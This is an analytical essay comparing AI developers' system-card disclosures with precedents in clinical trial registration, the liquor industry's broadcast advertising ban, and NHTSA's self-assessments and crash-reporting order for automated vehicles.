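Drug companies and researchers resisted registering trials at first because they feared paperwork and the loss of competitive secrets, but *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) calls their eventual response "overwhelming". Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, a rise of 73%. No new American law took effect in that period, so the journals' deadline is by far the most likely cause.

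Part of the jump came from a backlog of older trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that Japan's UMIN registry had a similar peak around September 2005, but then received fewer than 40 registrations a month for about two and a half years. Registrations grew quickly only from April 2009, two years after the health ministry began requiring applicants for its research grants to register their trials.

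Journals also published many unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study that found 28% of trials in ten leading general and specialist journals were unregistered. Another study found 39% across a wider set of journals. An editor who rejects an interesting paper may see it appear in a rival journal, so each editor has some reason to be lenient. Registration still became normal, which suggests that a gatekeeper doesn't have to catch every offender. A research team planning a trial that would take years and cost millions had little reason to count on finding a lenient editor when registering took so little effort.

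The journals had much less power to make sponsors report results, so that requirement had to come from someone else. A sponsor that wants to hide a bad result never submits it, so a journal can't punish the sponsor by refusing to publish it.

### A reporting law without fines

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires trial sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the trial, and allows the FDA to fine those that don't.

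Compliance was poor for years. Andrew Prayle and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2012 that only 22% of 738 trials covered by the law had posted results within a year. After the government clarified the rules, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials, 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The two studies identified covered trials differently, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

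When DeVito's study appeared, more than 12 years after the law passed, the FDA had not fined anyone. The largest fines, roughly $10,000 a day, can start only after a sponsor has received a formal notice of noncompliance and failed to act on it for 30 days. The FDA sent its first such notice in April 2021, so until then no late sponsor could incur daily fines. In the terms of the worked example on SB 53, the expected fine *f* was close to zero despite the large maximum.

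Clinical trial results are still often late or missing. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, a December 2025 paper, cites a finding that 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion. It also cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid reporting. An AI developer can similarly avoid reporting by keeping a model in preview.

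Some commonly quoted figures make compliance look worse than it is. When the government issued its clarifying rule in September 2016, the registry held over 224,000 studies and only about 23,000 sets of results, according to *Second thoughts on the final rule*. The law never covered most of those studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that it exempts observational research, behavioural studies and the earliest drug trials. Anyone measuring compliance first has to work out which trials the law covers.

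Sponsors with an application before the FDA behaved very differently. In the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, all 41 trials covered by the law had posted their results, compared with 10% of the earlier trials. All the unfavourable trials among the 41 were published, though there were only six. These sponsors needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, which gave them a strong reason to comply even without fines. Better administration may also partly explain the perfect record. Drug companies with products near approval have staff who handle regulatory paperwork, and DeVito's team found that industry complied more often than universities did.

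The law was harder to comply with than the journals' rule. The journals required a short form about a trial that hadn't started, while the law required results that might damage a product. Even with weak enforcement, the law produced thousands of results that the journals' rule could not have obtained. But the journals' rule was easier to enforce, because an editor could easily refuse a paper, whereas the FDA had to identify an offender, send a notice and be ready to defend a fine.

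Posted results aren't always reliable, either. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in prominent journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, but readers could find them only because researchers had to report their results in two public places, which AI developers rarely have to do.

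### Seagram breaks the liquor advertising ban

The liquor industry's norm was to abstain from broadcast advertising rather than to disclose information. After Prohibition ended in 1933, American distillers tried to placate its remaining supporters by not advertising on the radio. They made this a formal ban in 1936 and extended it to television in 1948, though no law required either step. Brewers and winemakers, whose products aroused less hostility, did not adopt such a ban.

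By 1996, sales of spirits had been falling for about 15 years, and the ban looked more and more like a gift to the makers of beer. Seagram, a large distiller, began to test it with a series of small steps:

- In March 1996 it advertised Crown Royal whisky on cable television during an equestrian event that few people watched.
- In June it ran the same advertisement on KRIS-TV, an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, after 9 p.m.
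- It then bought time on other local stations and, in October, on radio.

Seagram said the ban penalized spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions. The company received about 100 calls from consumers with mixed opinions after the Texas advertisement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. President Clinton appealed to the industry in June to keep the ban, but Seagram continued advertising.

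The Distilled Spirits Council, the industry's trade association, could have defended the ban but repealed it on 7 November 1996. The norm had lasted 48 years on television and ended less than eight months after the first breach. The council's president, Fred Meister, told The Christian Science Monitor that the First Amendment protected such advertising. The council had little reason to defend the ban against Seagram, because the other distillers faced the same falling sales and competition from beer.

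### Regulators who could only complain

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no authority over liquor advertising, but it licensed the television stations that aired the ads. In October 1996 its chairman, Reed Hundt, called Seagram's commercials "a troubling new development". Jeffrey Edelstein, a former head of standards at ABC, thought that mere questions from the FCC could have a "chilling effect" on stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*.

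The FCC never took stronger action. In 1997 Hundt and one colleague voted to open an inquiry, but they needed three votes and one of the five seats was vacant, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC deadlocks on inquiry into liquor advertising on TV* reports. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating whether distillers and brewers were aiming advertisements at minors, a separate question from whether Seagram had broken the industry's promise. By April 1998, Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported.

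### The networks hold out, and NBC turns back

The national broadcast networks kept refusing liquor advertisements for five years after the distillers gave up their ban. Their refusal mattered because they had the largest audiences, but it couldn't keep liquor advertisements off television. Local stations, including the NBC affiliate in Texas, made their own decisions, and distillers could advertise on cable instead. A cloud host that refused an undocumented AI model would have the same difficulty keeping it off the market if competitors were willing to sell it.

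NBC broke with the other networks in December 2001 when it made a deal with the British company Diageo and showed an advertisement for Smirnoff vodka during *Saturday Night Live*. Diageo's advertisements were to carry only warnings about alcohol abuse for the first four months, after which ordinary product advertising would follow.

NBC abandoned the plan on 20 March 2002, before it reached the second stage. Two House members had written that the deal smacked of profiteering. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*, NBC said that the House and Senate commerce committees had asked it to reconsider or risk having to explain its policy at hearings.

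Congress was unlikely to do much more than hold hearings. Lawyers expected a ban to face First Amendment problems, and Richard Kaplar of the Media Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that the subject was a priority for lawmakers. The threat still worked on NBC, presumably because it was a famous company with many other interests in Washington and stood to lose little money from one account. Seagram had more at stake when it ignored a president, because its core business was selling spirits.

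Congress got NBC to go back to refusing liquor advertisements, but it did not restore the distillers' own ban on them. By then the advertisements had appeared on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes, where they continued to run.

### What carries over from a norm of abstention

The distillers got little help from the fact that anyone watching television could see Seagram had broken their ban, though a norm should be easier to defend when breaches are visible. An AI developer's failure to publish a report is less obvious, because someone has to notice that the report is missing.

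A more important difference is what a firm gains by breaking the norm. A distiller that advertises may take customers from those that don't, giving every rival a reason to follow at once. An AI developer that skips a system card saves effort and avoids embarrassment, but doesn't by itself win customers from developers that publish. This may partly explain why the liquor ban fell so quickly, while Google and xAI returned to publishing reports after their lapses in 2025. AI developers' promises to hold back a model or slow down are more like the liquor ban, because a rival that breaks such a promise gains a market.

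Seagram's method applies to both kinds of norm. It started with an obscure cable broadcast and learned, at little risk, that there would be no serious penalty. Google's experimental label and OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model had a similar effect, whether or not the companies intended it, because each was a modest departure that a critic would struggle to turn into a scandal. The distillers' strongest competitors had also never joined their agreement, a problem that any agreement among American AI companies would share.

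### Safety self-assessments for driverless cars

The norm most like system cards began in September 2017, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, invited companies working on automated driving to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". Its guidance suggested 12 subjects to cover, such as how a company tests its system, the conditions in which the system can drive, and what the car does when something fails. Each company could choose its own format and keep its trade secrets.

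At first only Waymo, Google's sister company, published one. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, compared the document to marketing. Others followed slowly:

| Date | Companies that had published | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 16 | 62 companies with permits to test in California |
| 2020 | 23 | 66 companies with permits to test in California |
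| October 2024 | 27 | 59 companies active in the United States |

The last row comes from NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing in which the agency sought permission to keep asking for the documents. The row overstates the industry's compliance, because four of the 27 entries were dead links and two were ordinary web pages. That leaves 21 structured reports, from 36% of the companies. NHTSA expected about four new ones a year.

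By August 2026, NHTSA's public index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies and nine more whose links had been removed, including Uber and Lyft. Tesla was not on it. The guidance covers only systems that can do all of the driving. This excludes the driver assistance in Tesla's ordinary cars but seems to include the robotaxi service Tesla launched in 2025.

NHTSA estimated that a self-assessment took 600 hours of work, or about $70,600 in labour. A company that spends heavily on developing a driverless car can afford that, so most of those that didn't publish one probably saw too little benefit or worried about what they would have to write.

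NHTSA had no penalty to apply and did not seek one. In early 2019 it applauded the companies that had published. It said some states reviewed the documents before issuing permits, which gave those states some leverage. But the states differed a good deal. Arizona imposed few restrictions on testing even after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018.

### What reviewers found in the documents

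The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, reviewed the self-assessments after the Tempe crash. NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said in FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* that some were "quite detailed and technical" while others were "marketing brochures". In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB concluded that the self-assessments had "a very limited benefit" because companies submitted them voluntarily and NHTSA did not evaluate them.

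Some companies did better. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* found that the reports had generally become more informative, and called BMW's one of the most thorough. Uber published more in August 2020, after the NTSB had partly blamed its policies for the death in Tempe, and Laing (2020) describes this as an update to Uber's assessment in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. NHTSA nonetheless wrote in its filing that it knew of no company that had updated its assessment, perhaps because it counted only companies still in business.

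Even so, companies rarely updated their reports. Readers can learn little from a 2019 report about a car whose software the company has replaced many times since. AI developers have done much better on updates, because they normally publish something new with each major model.

In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment before testing and check whether each one was adequate. By 2021 the NTSB had marked NHTSA's response to both recommendations "unacceptable". In *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, the NTSB complained that NHTSA's voluntary guidance showed the agency was willing to let companies "define safety".

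The NTSB repeated its request when NHTSA sought to renew the programme. NHTSA replied that the documents would stay voluntary because its 2017 policy was voluntary and it was not revising that policy. The reply did not explain why the documents should be voluntary. A better defence is that NHTSA had no agreed way to judge whether an automated driving system was safe enough, so official approval could have misled the public. That is a good reason not to certify the documents, but it does not justify letting companies skip them.

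### The order that made crash reports compulsory

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It used an existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so it didn't need a new law. Its older reporting rules were of little use here because manufacturers reported only every three months, mostly when somebody had claimed a defect, and didn't have to say whether the car was driving itself.

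A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

NHTSA used this power against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged the person about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise showed NHTSA a video of the whole incident but left the dragging out of its written report. It also left the dragging out of a second report eight days later, and first described it in writing on 3 November.

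In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required it to report regularly to the agency for two years on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. The penalty thus gave NHTSA much of what a useful self-assessment would contain, but only from one company.

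California's response to the crash did far more commercial damage than NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, Fortune (2024) reported. A permit is worth more than the penalty to a robotaxi company, and the state could withdraw it within weeks, while the penalty took almost a year.

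### How the order changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only changed how companies file their reports, and the second took effect in May 2023. During the presidential transition of 2024, one of Donald Trump's teams reportedly recommended scrapping the programme. NHTSA kept it, but the third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, reduced what companies must report:

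| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report for towing alone |
| Minor crash of a driverless car | Report all of them monthly | Report only some, such as those with damage above $1,000 |
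| Month with no crashes | Confirm that there were none | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One report is normally enough |

NHTSA's reasons for the changes are fairly convincing. Its staff often didn't follow up for several days, so a one-day deadline mainly forced companies to keep people on duty at weekends. Duplicate reports also caused confusion. But Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the changes did not meaningfully address companies' failure to report crashes. Ending the monthly confirmations could make that problem worse, because a company that hides its crashes now looks the same as one that had none.

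The order remains in force. In its 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* for the crash reports, NHTSA counted 106 companies under the order and expected about 9,574 reports a year. It received 14 public comments, most of which supported an extension, and left the requirements unchanged.

### What crash counts leave out

Compulsory crash reports describe what went wrong on a particular day, so they have not replaced the voluntary self-assessments, in which a company is supposed to explain why it thought its car was safe to put on the road.

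Crash counts are also a poor way to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash. In a made-up example, one company reports 50 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 10 over half a million. The first has five times as many crashes but a quarter of the crash rate, at 5 per million miles against 20. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so readers can't calculate crash rates from NHTSA's data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, asked NHTSA to have companies explain in their self-assessments how they would publish such figures. NHTSA declined for the same reason it gave the NTSB.

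Officials have since considered stronger rules. According to Mondaq, NHTSA said in 2025 that it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which might require companies to report fleet sizes and mileage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

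Incident reports would be less informative about the worst dangers from AI than about defects in driverless cars. Driverless cars have frequent small crashes, so NHTSA can spot a defect before it kills many people. An AI model might help someone build a biological weapon without any minor incidents beforehand. The evidence a regulator would need is in the tests the developer ran before release.
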